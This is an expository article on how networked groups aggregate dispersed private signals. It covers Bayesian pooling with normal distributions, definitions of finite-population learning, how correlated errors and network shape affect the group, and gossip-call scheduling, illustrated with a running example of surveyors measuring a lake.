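# Finite-population learning on networks: how groups aggregate dispersed private information, and how fast

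## Private signals, networks and the pooled estimate

The theory of finite-population learning on networks deals with groups of a given size in which each member has a little evidence about the same unknown quantity and can communicate with only some of the others. For example, four surveyors want to know the depth of a lake at one spot. Each has measured it once with a weighted line, and each reading is off by some random amount. They can communicate only through one-way radio links from surveyors 2 and 3 to surveyor 1 and from surveyor 4 to surveyor 3. If one person had all four readings, a short calculation would give the best estimate the evidence allows. For groups that can't pool their readings this way, the theory covers whose reading reaches whom, how long that takes, and how much accuracy the group loses.

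### Where the question comes from

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet studied majority votes on questions with one right answer, such as a jury's verdict. He showed that if voters err independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability tends to one as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 voters is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the result was largely forgotten until Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958. Similarly, the average of many independent numerical estimates converges on the truth, provided that each is correct in expectation. Francis Galton found that the median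 guess of an ox's weight at a 1906 cattle fair was within 0.8% of the actual figure.

Voters who share information sources or follow the same opinion leaders tend to be wrong together. This lack of independence can reduce or even reverse the advantage of a larger group (*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, 2025).

Condorcet's voters also have somebody to count their votes. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) considered a society in which nobody can combine the relevant knowledge in this way, because it exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. He thought the crucial problem was how to get such knowledge to the people who make plans with it, and he saw the price system as a large part of the solution. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users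 economise on tin without knowing why. The surveyors have no market to combine their knowledge into a price, only their links to one another. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) start from Hayek's point and ask how the network of observation and communication shapes what a society ends up believing.

### What a reading is worth

The *state*, θ, is the unknown quantity, which in the example is the depth of the lake. Before measuring, the surveyors share a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they already believe, perhaps from an old chart. A *private signal* is one person's noisy observation of the state. *Dynamics of information exchange in endogenous social networks* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2014) sets out a model that uses the normal (bell-shaped) distribution for both the prior and the signals, and *Multi-Agent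 Inference in Social Networks* (Fan, Tong and Zeng) simplifies it. The state has variance 1/ρ around the prior mean. Agent i, a member of the group, receives the signal sᵢ = θ + zᵢ, where the error zᵢ has mean zero and variance 1/τ and is independent of the state and of everyone else's error.

The quantities ρ and τ are *precisions*. A precision is one divided by a variance, so a good instrument has a high precision and a vague prior a low one. It is the convenient unit here because precisions add. To combine the prior with k signals, Bayes' rule multiplies their densities, and each density is an exponential whose exponent is minus one half of a precision times a squared distance. Multiplying the densities therefore adds the exponents. The coefficient of θ² in the sum is −(ρ + kτ)/2, which is the coefficient in a normal density of precision ρ + kτ. An agent who holds k distinct signals thus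 has

posterior precision = ρ + kτ

expected squared error = 1/(ρ + kτ)

and the best estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean μ and the signals, (ρμ + τ(s₁ + … + sₖ))/(ρ + kτ). With ρ = τ = 1 the numbers are as follows.

| Distinct signals held (k) | Posterior precision | Expected squared error | Its square root, a typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.091 | 0.30 |
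| 100 | 101 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

The prior alone leaves an expected squared error of 1, and an agent's own signal halves it. Each further signal helps less. The second reduces the error by 0.167, the eleventh by 0.0076 and the hundred-and-first by about 0.0001. When delay hurts agents, they therefore have good reason to stop collecting signals well before they have heard from everybody.

The error formula depends on the number of signals but not on their values, so anyone who knows how many distinct signals an agent will hold can calculate the agent's expected accuracy before any depth is measured. Most results in this field rely on this property, which requires some assumptions. Fan and colleagues point out that agents who did not know ρ and τ would have to estimate them from the signals, and the count would no longer be enough. Independence also matters as much here as it did for Condorcet.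 If all four surveyors had cut their lines from the same stretched rope, averaging would not remove the error they shared.

### The pooled estimate

The *pooled estimate* is the best estimate that someone holding all n signals in the group would make. Its precision is ρ + nτ. Suppose the old chart gives the depth as 20 metres, the four readings are 21.2, 20.4, 19.9 and 20.9 metres, and the chart and each reading have precision 1. The pooled estimate is then the average of these five numbers, 20.48 metres, with an expected squared error of 0.2. Surveyor 1, working alone, would average 20 and 21.2 to get 20.6 metres, with an expected squared error of 0.5. Surveyor 4, also alone, would get 20.45 metres, which is close to the pooled estimate by luck. Expected squared error is an average over many lakes, so a badly informed agent can still do well on any one of them. When the agents have no prior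 knowledge (ρ = 0), the pooled estimate is the simple average of the signals. *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators* (Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz, 2010) uses this version.

No pattern of communication can lower the expected error below 1/(ρ + nτ), because communication creates no new signals. The pooled estimate is therefore the benchmark for *aggregation*, the extent to which members' estimates reflect the signals scattered across the group. In *Communication Learning in Social Networks*, an earlier version of their work, Fan, Tong and Zeng (2012) stress the advantage of fixing n. When a population grows without limit, every newcomer brings another signal, so accuracy may rise because there is more evidence rather than because communication is better. With n fixed, the amount of evidence is constant, and any shortfall from the benchmark comes from how the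 evidence spreads. Whether the group as a whole has learned then depends on how many members' estimates come close enough to the state, and with what probability.

### Links, distance and neighbourhoods

A *network* is a set of agents and the links between them. A link is *directed* if information can flow along it one way only, like the surveyors' radio links, and *undirected* if it can flow both ways. An agent's *neighbours* are the agents it is linked to, and its *degree* is the number of neighbours it has. In a directed network, degree splits into the *in-degree*, the number of agents it hears from, and the *out-degree*, the number it can send to. Surveyor 1 has in-degree 2 and out-degree 0. The direction of the arrows varies between papers. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) draws each link from the observer to the person observed, so an agent's in-degree there is the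 number of agents who observe it.

A *path* is a chain of links from one agent to another, and the *distance* between them is the number of links on the shortest path. Surveyor 4 is at distance 2 from surveyor 1, but no path exists in the other direction, so that distance is infinite. The longest distance in a network is its *diameter*. An agent's *l-step neighbourhood* consists of the agent and everyone whose information can reach the agent over at most l links. Surveyor 1's one-step neighbourhood is surveyors 1, 2 and 3, and the two-step neighbourhood is the whole group.

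In each round, agents pass the readings they hold along their links. After the first round, surveyor 1 holds readings 1, 2 and 3, and surveyor 3 holds readings 3 and 4. In the second round, surveyor 3 relays reading 4 to surveyor 1, who then reaches the pooled estimate. Surveyors 2 and 4 have no incoming links, so they never learn more than their own readings. Surveyor 3 never receives readings 1 and 2, so only surveyor 1 ever reaches the pooled estimate.

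### What can pass along a link

In this account, the surveyors exchange *tagged signals*, which are original readings labelled with the name of the person who took them. Acemoglu and colleagues build their model on such messages. The tags let a recipient recognise a reading that arrives twice and count it once, so agents lose only time.

More often people pass on *estimates*. After the first round, surveyor 3 could report only an estimate, 20.27 metres, which combines the chart with readings 3 and 4. If surveyor 1 knows the prior, the precisions and that the figure includes two readings, she can still recover their sum, which is all she needs from them to compute the pooled estimate. Three times the unrounded estimate, minus 20, is 40.8. Mossel and colleagues show that on any connected network with two-way links, agents who know the whole network, remember everything and apply Bayes' rule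 without error all arrive at the pooled estimate within 2nD rounds, where D is the diameter. People who cannot do these calculations will count some readings more than once, an error that DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call persuasion bias.

Sometimes agents see only each other's *actions*. Suppose surveyor 3 only marks the spot as safe for a boat that needs 20 metres of water. Surveyor 1 learns that surveyor 3's estimate is above 20, but not whether it is 20.27 or 25. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare seeing signals with seeing only choices in a model where people choose between two options one after another. If people can see all earlier signals, their beliefs come arbitrarily close to the truth. If they can see only earlier choices, the precision of what they learn from others never exceeds a finite limit, and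 the group often settles on the wrong option.

Tagged signals generally carry more information than estimates, and estimates generally carry more than actions. A person can work out the estimate from the signals and the action from the estimate, but usually cannot recover the signals from the estimate or the estimate from the action. A coarser action reveals less about the estimate. Mossel and Tamuz give the example of traders, whose bids may reveal exactly what they think an asset is worth, while another kind of action may reveal only whether they find it overpriced.

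### When one agent's best choice depends on another's

So far, the surveyors have waited as long as there was anything to hear. Fan and colleagues use the same four-agent network to show what happens when waiting reduces the payoff. Each agent chooses how many rounds to listen before making an estimate. The payoff is a constant ψ minus the squared error, multiplied by γ for every round of waiting. An agent who has stopped listening still passes on the signals it already has but takes in no new ones. With ψ = 1, γ = 0.9 and both precisions at 0.5, agents 2 and 4 stop at once because they have nobody to hear. The table below shows the expected payoffs of agents 1 and 3 for each combination of their choices, with agent 1's payoff first in each cell.

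| | Agent 3 stops at once | Agent 3 waits one round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stops at once | 0, 0 | 0, 0.3 |
| Agent 1 waits one round | 0.45, 0 | 0.45, 0.3 |
| Agent 1 waits two rounds | 0.405, 0 | 0.486, 0.3 |

Agent 3 does better by waiting one round, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1's best choice depends on agent 3's. If agent 3 stops at once, signal 4 never gets past agent 4's link, so a second round would bring agent 1 nothing and it should wait only one. If agent 3 waits one round, agent 1 should wait two. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only their own. In the only equilibrium here, agents 2 and 4 stop at once, agent 3 waits one round and agent 1 waits two.

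In the 2012 version, Fan and colleagues made the agents less patient, with γ = 0.5, and kept everything else the same. Agent 3 still waits one round. Agent 1 now expects 0.25 from waiting one round and 0.15 from waiting two, so it stops after one. Its estimate then uses three signals and has an expected squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the pooled estimate, although agent 3, one link away, already has the missing signal.

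## What it means for a finite population to learn

None of the impatient surveyors reaches the pooled estimate, but all four may be close enough to the true depth for their purposes. Whether the group has learned depends on the standard. Four standards recur in the literature, and a group can meet one and fail another: the members agree with one another, they agree on the truth, their estimates use all the evidence in the group, or most of them are probably close to the truth.

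### Agreement and the evidence behind it

A group reaches *agreement* when all its members end with the same estimate, belief or action. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (2022) proves that agents who apply Bayes' rule always reach agreement in the long run if they keep observing their neighbours on a connected network (one with a path between any two agents). Two neighbours cannot settle on different beliefs, because each could still improve their own belief by taking account of the other's.

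People can also agree while knowing nothing about the state. Mossel and Tamuz give an example that amounts to two agents who each see the toss of a different fair coin. The state is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. Whatever an agent sees, the other coin is equally likely to match or differ, so each agent reports a probability of one half and learns nothing from the other's report. They agree immediately and permanently, although the two tosses together would reveal the state.

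Such cases are unusual. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied two agents who start from the same prior and report their beliefs back and forth. The agents always converge on a common belief, which may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly. But with probability 1, a single exchange brings them to the belief that direct sharing would have given. In the coin example, if each coin came up heads 60% of the time, an agent who saw heads would put the chance that the coins differ at 0.4, and an agent who saw tails would put it at 0.6, so one report would reveal the toss behind it. The tosses stay hidden with fair coins only because both outcomes lead to the same report.

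Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2011), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, showed that agreement on beliefs implies *full aggregation* whenever the signals are independent given the state. Full aggregation means that every member holds the belief or estimate that the pooled evidence supports. The coins violate the independence condition, because if the state is 0, one toss determines the other. Here is the proof for a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

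1. Score each signal by the logarithm of how much more probable it is when the state is 1 than when it is 0. With independent signals, the group's total evidence is the sum Z of the scores, and the pooled belief rises with Z.
2. Suppose that everyone ends with the same belief B. Agent i's own score is part of what agent i knows, and B already takes it into account. Among all the cases that lead to the same B, agent i's score is therefore uncorrelated with the pooled belief.
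3. This is true of every agent, so the sum Z is also uncorrelated with the pooled belief in those cases.
4. A quantity that varies can't be uncorrelated with something that always rises with it. Z therefore does not vary once B is given, and B must equal the pooled belief.

The result holds however the agents communicated. If their private beliefs are only uncorrelated given the state, they may agree on a belief that differs from the pooled belief, but the probability that the agreed choice is wrong is still at most 4D/(n + D), where D measures how noisy a signal is. According to *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025), Kong and Schoenebeck, among others, have since found further conditions on the prior under which agreement implies aggregation.

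Agreement on an action guarantees much less than agreement on a belief. In another example from Mossel and Tamuz, each member of a large population has a signal about a yes-or-no question that is right with probability 2/3. The first hundred members, the "Senate", pool their signals and announce the better answer. Everyone else follows, because a single signal with odds of 2 to 1 can't outweigh the verdict of a hundred. The Senate is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and otherwise the whole population agrees on the right answer. But this error rate is the same for a thousand members as for a billion, because the signals of everyone outside the Senate are never used.

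A group can also use all its evidence and still be wrong. If the four surveyors had two-way links to each other, all would hold the pooled estimate after one round. With all precisions at 1, that estimate is within 0.2 metres of the true depth only 35% of the time, because four rough readings contain too little information. Conversely, surveyors with excellent instruments but no radios will all be close to the truth, though no two will report exactly the same depth.

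### Three meanings of an infinite population

Much of the theory concerns infinite populations, and the word "infinite" has three different meanings in it.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a sequence of growing finite networks, which they call a *society*, and describe how the probability of a good outcome changes as the network size n increases. Two neighbours may have many sources in common however large the network is.

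*Information Percolation with Equilibrium Search Dynamics* (Duffie, Malamud and Manso, 2008) instead assumes a continuum of agents, as numerous as the points on a line. Each agent arrives with some signals and looks for others. When two agents meet, they tell each other their current estimate and the number of signals behind it. In a continuum, the probability that they have met before, or that their earlier contacts overlap, is zero. They can therefore add their numbers of signals, so an agent with three signals and an agent with five both leave with eight. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that passing on beliefs is then equivalent to passing on signals, which avoids double counting.

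The same rule fails in a small group. Suppose A meets B and C meets D, and then A meets C and B meets D. All four people now hold all four signals. If A meets B again, adding the numbers gives eight signals in a group that has only four.

With a continuum of agents, chance also has no effect on the group's overall accuracy. Duffie, Malamud and Manso prove that, given the state, the distribution of estimates across the population at any time is fixed, and so is the share of agents who miss the state by more than a given margin. In a finite group, this share depends on the particular errors in the agents' signals, so the same group may do well on one problem and badly on the next.

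In the third kind of model, people choose one after another, as in the comparison by Bikhchandani and colleagues, and the queue is infinitely long. Mossel and colleagues note that in some versions each person sees only some of the earlier choices. Information travels only from earlier people to later ones.

### Learning in the limit

Acemoglu and colleagues define learning for a sequence of growing networks. An agent is right if the agent's estimate x satisfies |x − θ| ≤ ε, and W is the share of agents who are wrong. The society achieves *ε, δ-asymptotic learning* if

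lim sup P(W > ε) < δ as n → ∞.

In words, once the population is large enough, the probability that more than a fraction ε of agents are wrong stays below δ. *Perfect asymptotic learning* means that this probability tends to zero as the population grows, for every ε above zero.

The definition uses ε both as the margin of error and as the share of agents who may exceed it. With ε = 0.1, 10% of the agents may miss by more than 0.1 metres. If the surveyors measured in centimetres, the same margin would be 10, which makes no sense as a share. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the definition could use a separate tolerance for the share.

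A limit also does not determine how well any particular network learns. A society can achieve perfect asymptotic learning even if its members have no links until the population reaches a million and all link to each other from then on. With a population of 5,000, its members could not learn from each other because they would have no links.

Fan and colleagues fixed n because the evidence grows with the population, and the same objection applies to these limits. Suppose that ρ = τ = 1 and that each surveyor always hears 1% of the population's readings, counting their own. In a group of 100, each surveyor holds one reading and comes within 0.2 metres of the truth about 22% of the time. In a group of 10,000, each holds 100 readings and comes that close about 96% of the time. The network spreads the same fraction of the evidence in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the extra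 readings. Results about limits, though still true, therefore can't by themselves show how well a network spreads information.

### Learning at a given size

*(ε, η, δ)-learning*, or *finite-population learning*, is the definition that Fan and colleagues propose for a single network of n agents. It holds if

P(W ≥ η) ≤ δ.

Here ε is the largest error that still counts as correct, η is the share of wrong agents at which the group counts as having failed, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of failure. For example, with ε = 0.2, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a group of 100 surveyors has learned if the probability that ten or more of them misjudge the depth by over 0.2 metres is at most 5%. The probability is taken over both the unknown depth and the errors in the readings. When agents choose how long to listen, the same network can have several equilibria with different outcomes. For that case,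 Fan and colleagues offer a cautious version of the definition, which requires the worst equilibrium to meet the standard.

Fan and colleagues then return to growing networks. *Perfect learning* occurs if there is a sequence of values δₙ, shrinking to zero, such that the network of size n achieves (ε, η, δₙ)-learning for every n. They call this stronger than the earlier definition because it covers every network on the way to the limit, not only the limit. But the early values of δₙ may be close to 1, so for fixed ε and η perfect learning occurs exactly when the probability of failure tends to zero. In one respect the earlier definition is stricter, since it must hold for every ε. The new definition adds the sequence δₙ, which shows how reliable the group is at a given size, such as n = 100 or n = 10,000. Here too, the evidence grows with n. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest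 studying societies in which the total information grows more slowly, for instance with the logarithm of the population.

### Speed in time and rate in population size

Fan and colleagues call the sequence δₙ the *learning rate*. It describes how the probability of failure falls as the population grows. Other authors use similar terms for the *speed of learning in time*, or how fast beliefs improve from one round to the next in a fixed population.

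Duffie, Giroux and Manso (2008), in *Information Percolation*, calculate a speed in time. Agents in a continuum meet others at random, λ times a year on average, and share everything they know. If they meet in pairs, the share of agents who hold the combined initial information of exactly j people after t years is

e^(−λt) (1 − e^(−λt))^(j−1).

With one meeting a year, 0.7% of the agents have met nobody after five years, and the average agent holds the initial information of 148 people. Beliefs converge on the truth exponentially at rate λ, the rate at which each agent attends meetings. Larger meetings do not change this rate, because the share of agents who have been to no meeting by time t is e^(−λt) whatever the size of the meetings. The calculation can't carry over unchanged to a group of 100, because nobody there can hold the information of 148 people.

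Two networks can have the same learning rate and very different speeds. If 100 surveyors stand in a row and each has two-way links to their immediate neighbours, a reading takes 99 rounds to travel from one end to the other. If all 100 are linked to each other, it takes one. Both groups reach the pooled estimate and fail equally often if everyone waits until the readings have spread, and this holds at every population size. Isolated surveyors finish at once, but their estimates don't improve as more surveyors arrive. Learning rate and speed coincide only in the queue, because each step in time adds one person.

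Fan and colleagues prefer to state the rate in terms of population size because their agents make only one estimate each, after different numbers of rounds, so there are no repeated decisions over which to measure the group's improvement.

### How often one agent is right

The probability that a single agent is right follows from the normal distribution. After an agent has seen k distinct signals, the agent's belief about θ is normal, centred on the estimate x, with precision ρ + τk. The standardised miss

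(θ − x) √(ρ + τk)

therefore has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent is right when this quantity lies between −ε√(ρ + τk) and +ε√(ρ + τk). Statisticians write such probabilities with the error function, erf(x) = (2/√π) ∫₀ˣ e^(−t²) dt. A standard normal variable lies between −a and a with probability erf(a/√2), so

P(agent is right) = erf( ε √((ρ + τk)/2) ).

Like the expected squared error, this probability depends on the number of readings but not on their values.

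With ρ = τ = 1 and ε = 0.2, an agent with only their own signal is right 22.3% of the time, and an agent with 100 signals is right 95.6% of the time.

### A sufficient and a necessary condition

Let A be the average of these probabilities over the n agents, where agent i holds kᵢ signals:

A = (1/n) Σ erf( ε √((ρ + τkᵢ)/2) ).

A is also the expected share of agents who are right, so the expected value of W is 1 − A. This is true whether or not the agents' errors are related, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. Fan and colleagues derive two conditions from it:

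- (ε, η, δ)-learning occurs if A ≥ 1 − ηδ.
- (ε, η, δ)-learning does not occur if A < (1 − η)(1 − δ).

Both follow from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches a positive level c is at most its expected value divided by c. For instance, if the average income in a town is 30,000, at most a tenth of its people can earn 300,000 or more.

The sufficient condition follows from applying the inequality to the share of wrong agents at level η. This gives P(W ≥ η) ≤ (1 − A)/η, and the right-hand side is at most δ exactly when A ≥ 1 − ηδ. The necessary condition follows from applying the inequality to the share of right agents. The group avoids failure only if more than 1 − η of its members are right, which has probability at most A/(1 − η). Failure therefore has probability at least 1 − A/(1 − η), which exceeds δ exactly when A < (1 − η)(1 − δ).

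With ε = 0.2, η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ρ = τ = 1, learning is certain if A is at least 0.995 and impossible if A is below 0.855. If everyone holds the same number of signals, each person needs 53 signals for A to reach 0.855 and 196 for it to reach 0.995.

Since an agent always holds at least their own signal and at most all n, Fan and colleagues obtain a corollary that requires no knowledge of the network or of the agents' choices:

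- Learning does not occur if erf(ε√((ρ + τn)/2)) < (1 − η)(1 − δ).
- Learning occurs if erf(ε√((ρ + τ)/2)) ≥ 1 − ηδ.

With the numbers above, a group of 52 or fewer can't learn however well its members communicate, because even the pooled estimate is too imprecise. If each surveyor's own reading had a precision of 196 or more, the group would learn without any links.

### The gap between the conditions

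When A lies between the two thresholds, neither condition determines whether the population learns. In the example, this happens whenever everyone holds between 53 and 195 signals. Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for this wide gap. First, Markov's inequality is simple but loose, and a sharper inequality might narrow the gap but would make the condition more complicated. Second, the conditions use only an average of the numbers k₁, …, kₙ rather than all the information in them.

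A group of 100 with A = 0.956 illustrates the looseness. On average 4.4 agents are wrong, which could mean that exactly ten are wrong on 44% of lakes and nobody is wrong on the rest, or that four or five are wrong on every lake. With η = 0.1, the first group fails 44% of the time and the second never fails. A guarantee based on A alone has to cover both groups, so it can't rule out a 44% failure rate for either.

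A sharper inequality would still leave part of the gap open, because the complete list of signal counts doesn't determine the probability of failure either. Agents can hold equally many signals and yet hold the same ones or different ones, and this decides whether they go wrong together. If two agents hold k signals each and have m of them in common, the correlation between their errors is

(ρ + τm)/(ρ + τk).

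The term ρ is there because everyone starts from the same prior. An error in the old chart shifts all the estimates in the same direction, including those of surveyors who never communicate.

### What shared errors do to the group

With n = 100, ρ = τ = 1, ε = 0.2 and η = 0.1 as before, an isolated agent is right about 22% of the time, and only 31% of the time even when the true depth matches the chart exactly. The group needs more than 90 of its 100 agents to be right, so it is practically certain to fail if they are isolated. The necessary condition gives only a lower bound of 75% on the probability of failure.

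Now suppose every agent is linked to every other and listens for one round. All 100 agents then hold the same signals and make the same estimate, so they are either all right or all wrong. They are all wrong with probability 4.4%, so the group achieves learning with δ = 0.05. The sufficient condition guarantees only δ = 0.044/0.1, or about 0.44, which is ten times the actual failure probability. The factor of ten comes from dividing by η = 0.1, but η doesn't affect the failure probability when the agents are always right or wrong together.

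In the next example, 10,000 agents are split into 100 separate *cliques*, groups of 100 in which everyone has a link to everyone else. Each agent still holds 100 signals and is still right 95.6% of the time. Different cliques share no signals, so the correlation between their errors is only 1/101, which comes from the common prior. The population now fails only if at least ten cliques are wrong about the same lake. On average 4.4 cliques are wrong, and the probability of ten or more is about 1.4%.

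The table below adds two other ways to arrange 10,000 agents. In one, each agent hears 99 others picked at random. In the other, everyone hears the same committee of 100 agents, who also hear each other. The last column shows the probability of failure under a stricter standard, η = 0.01.

| Network | Signals per agent | Average share right | Probability that 10% or more are wrong | Probability that 1% or more are wrong |
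|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 isolated agents | 1 | 22.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| One clique of 100 | 100 | 95.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100 cliques of 100 | 100 | 95.6% | 1.4% | 98.9% |
| 10,000 agents, each hearing 99 at random | 100 | 95.6% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 agents, all hearing the same committee | 100 or 101 | 95.7% | 5.7% | 7.2% |

Individual accuracy is almost the same in the last four rows, and the sufficient condition gives nearly the same guarantee for all of them, but the probability of failure under the 10% standard ranges from almost nothing to 5.7%. The agents who hear the committee are slightly more accurate as individuals than the agents in cliques, because most of them hold one more signal. As a population, however, they fail four times as often, because misleading committee signals affect nearly everybody.

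Under the 1% standard, the ranking changes. With 100 cliques, at least one is almost always wrong, and one clique is 1% of the population. On nearly every lake, about 4.4% of the agents are wrong when links are random. Shared errors are now an advantage because they concentrate the mistakes in a few cases and leave the whole population right in the others. Independent errors spread the same number of mistakes evenly, which protects against a large failure but makes a small one almost certain. Whether the group succeeds therefore depends on its members' average accuracy, how much their sources overlap, and how many wrong members the group can tolerate.

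## How far signals travel when everyone passes them on

A group's average accuracy depends on how many signals each member holds, and the network limits how fast that number can grow. This limit is reached when all agents pass on every tagged signal they hold in every round and nobody stops listening. After l rounds, each agent then holds exactly the signals of everyone in their l-step neighbourhood, so the number of signals they hold depends only on the shape of the network.

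### Four networks

On a ring where everyone exchanges signals with the person on either side, each round adds one signal from each direction, so an agent holds 2l + 1 signals after l rounds. On a large square grid where everyone is linked to the four nearest agents, there are 4d agents at distance d, so an agent holds 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + l) = 2l² + 2l + 1 signals after l rounds. In a *star*, one central agent, the hub, has a two-way link to every other agent, and there are no other links. After one round the hub holds all n signals and the others hold two each. After the second, everyone holds all n. In a complete network, where every pair is linked, everyone holds all n after one round.

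The table gives the counts for 100 agents, with ρ = τ = 1 and ε = 0.2 as before. The grid has ten rows of ten and wraps around, so the last agent in each row and column is linked to the first.

| Network | Links | Signals after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Chance of being right after 3 rounds | Rounds until everyone holds all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 100 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 43% | 50 |
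| Grid | 200 | 5 | 13 | 25 | 69% | 10 |
| Star | 99 | 2 (hub: 100) | 100 | 100 | 96% | 2 |
| Complete | 4,950 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96% | 1 |

If the grid had borders, a corner agent would hold only 10 signals after three rounds and be right 49% of the time.

The ring needs 26 rounds to give everyone at least 53 signals, the minimum for learning with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and the grid needs 5. The star does almost as well as the complete network with one fiftieth of the links, but it relies on the hub to pass signals on.

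Agents who are close together also collect nearly the same signals. After three rounds, two adjacent agents on the ring share six of their seven signals, so the correlation between their errors is 7/8. Agents more than six places apart share no signals, and their errors have a correlation of 1/8, which comes only from the common prior. Mistakes on the ring therefore tend to occur in runs of neighbouring agents.

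### Diameter and the last signal to arrive

An agent reaches the pooled estimate when the signal from the most distant agent arrives. Fan and colleagues use the distance to that agent as the most rounds an agent would consider waiting. The whole group finishes after a number of rounds equal to the network's diameter, shown in the table's last column. If a signal cannot reach some agent, as with the surveyors' one-way radios, the group never finishes.

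The number of links per agent limits how small the diameter can be. If nobody has more than three links, an agent has at most 3 others at distance 1, 6 at distance 2, then 12, 24 and 48. That makes at most 94 agents within five links, including the agent itself, so a group of 100 needs at least six rounds however it arranges its links.

Networks with the same diameter can differ greatly in how much agents learn in the earlier rounds. For example, suppose 91 agents form a clique and the other nine form a line attached to one of its members. The diameter is 10, the same as for the grid. But after one round, the members of the clique hold at least 91 signals each and are right about 94% of the time, compared with 38% for the agents on the grid. The agent at the end of the line holds ten signals after nine rounds and receives the other ninety together in the tenth.

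### The order of communication

In the models of Acemoglu and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues, rounds happen at random times, but the whole network communicates in each round. Agents can therefore predict how many signals they will receive in each one. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if only one link became active at a time, agents would have to form beliefs about how much information the next exchange would bring.

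When links become active one at a time, who learns which signals depends on the order. Suppose A and B can talk, and B and C can talk, but A and C can't. If A and B talk first, and then B and C, C learns A's signal through B, but A doesn't learn C's. In the opposite order, A learns C's signal, but C doesn't learn A's. Either way, they need a third conversation before all three know every signal.

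A signal can only follow a path whose links become active in the right order, which *Sharp Thresholds in Random Simple Temporal Graphs* (Casteigts, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) calls a temporal path. Unlike reachability over ordinary two-way links, reachability along temporal paths need not be symmetric or transitive. In the second ordering, C's signal reaches A, but A's doesn't reach C because B talked to C before hearing from A. Transitivity fails too, since A's signal reaches B and B's reaches C.

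The effect grows with the length of the chain. Suppose 100 people stand in a row and each adjacent pair talks once. If the conversations run from left to right, the person on the far right ends up with all 100 signals, and the average person has about 51. If the same conversations happen in a different order, with persons 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on talking first and the remaining pairs afterwards, nobody ends up with more than four.

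### The fewest calls that suffice

In a *call*, two agents tell each other everything they hold. According to *Greedy Gossiping* (Williams, 2025), Boyd asked in 1971 how many calls n people need before everyone knows everything, and several mathematicians independently found the answer, which is 2n − 4 for four or more people. *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* (2019) describes a schedule that achieves this number. First, everyone except four people, a, b, c and d, calls a. Then a calls b, c calls d, a calls d, and b calls c, after which these four know everything. Finally, a calls everyone outside the four. For 100 people this takes 96 + 4 + 96 = 196 calls.

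The shape of the network makes almost no difference to the minimum number of calls. *Simple epistemic planning* (2016) gives the minimum as 2n − 4 if the network contains a cycle of four agents, and 2n − 3 otherwise. A group of 100 needs 196 calls on the grid or the complete network and 197 on the ring or the star. Shape does affect elapsed time. Calls between separate pairs can take place at once, but a signal on the ring must still cross 50 links to reach the opposite side.

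A group whose members don't need every signal can manage with far fewer calls. Bursian and Kokhas (2026), in *The partial gossip problem revisited*, study the smallest number of calls that leaves everyone with at least k signals when anyone may call anyone. The formula for this number is older, but they found an error in its published proof and supplied a correct proof. For 100 agents, the formula gives the following numbers.

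| Signals everyone holds, at least | Fewest calls | Chance of being right with that many signals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 27% |
| 7 | 99 | 43% |
| 25 | 117 | 69% |
| 53 | 146 | 86% |
| 100 | 196 | 96% |

The first 99 calls guarantee each person only seven signals, but the next 18 guarantee each person another 18. This is because an extra call at the very start can benefit many people. Once X and Y have shared their signals, someone who would later have received only X's signal receives Y's as well. Bursian and Kokhas prove that one such opening call can add at most one signal to anyone's count.

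Williams asks instead how to schedule a limited number of calls so that agents hold as many signals as possible in total. The best plan is for everyone to call one hub in turn, and then for the hub to call them back. After the first 99 calls, the average agent holds about 51 signals and is right about 79% of the time, but the first caller still holds only two. The same 99 calls could have given everyone at least seven signals, so the best schedule depends on whether the group cares about its average member or its worst-informed one.

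### Random calls

Often nobody plans the calls. Suppose that each call is between two agents picked at random from the group. When i agents hold a given signal, i(n − i) of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs would pass it to someone new. With 100 agents, the signal takes 50 calls on average to reach a second agent, about two to get from the 50th agent to the 51st, and 50 to get from the 99th to the last. Reaching everyone takes an average of (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) calls, or about 513 for 100 agents.

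For large n this is close to n ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Casteigts and colleagues prove the following values, which become exact, in proportion, as the population grows:

- ½ n ln n calls until two particular agents have each other's signals
- n ln n calls until a particular agent holds all the signals
- 1½ n ln n calls until everyone does

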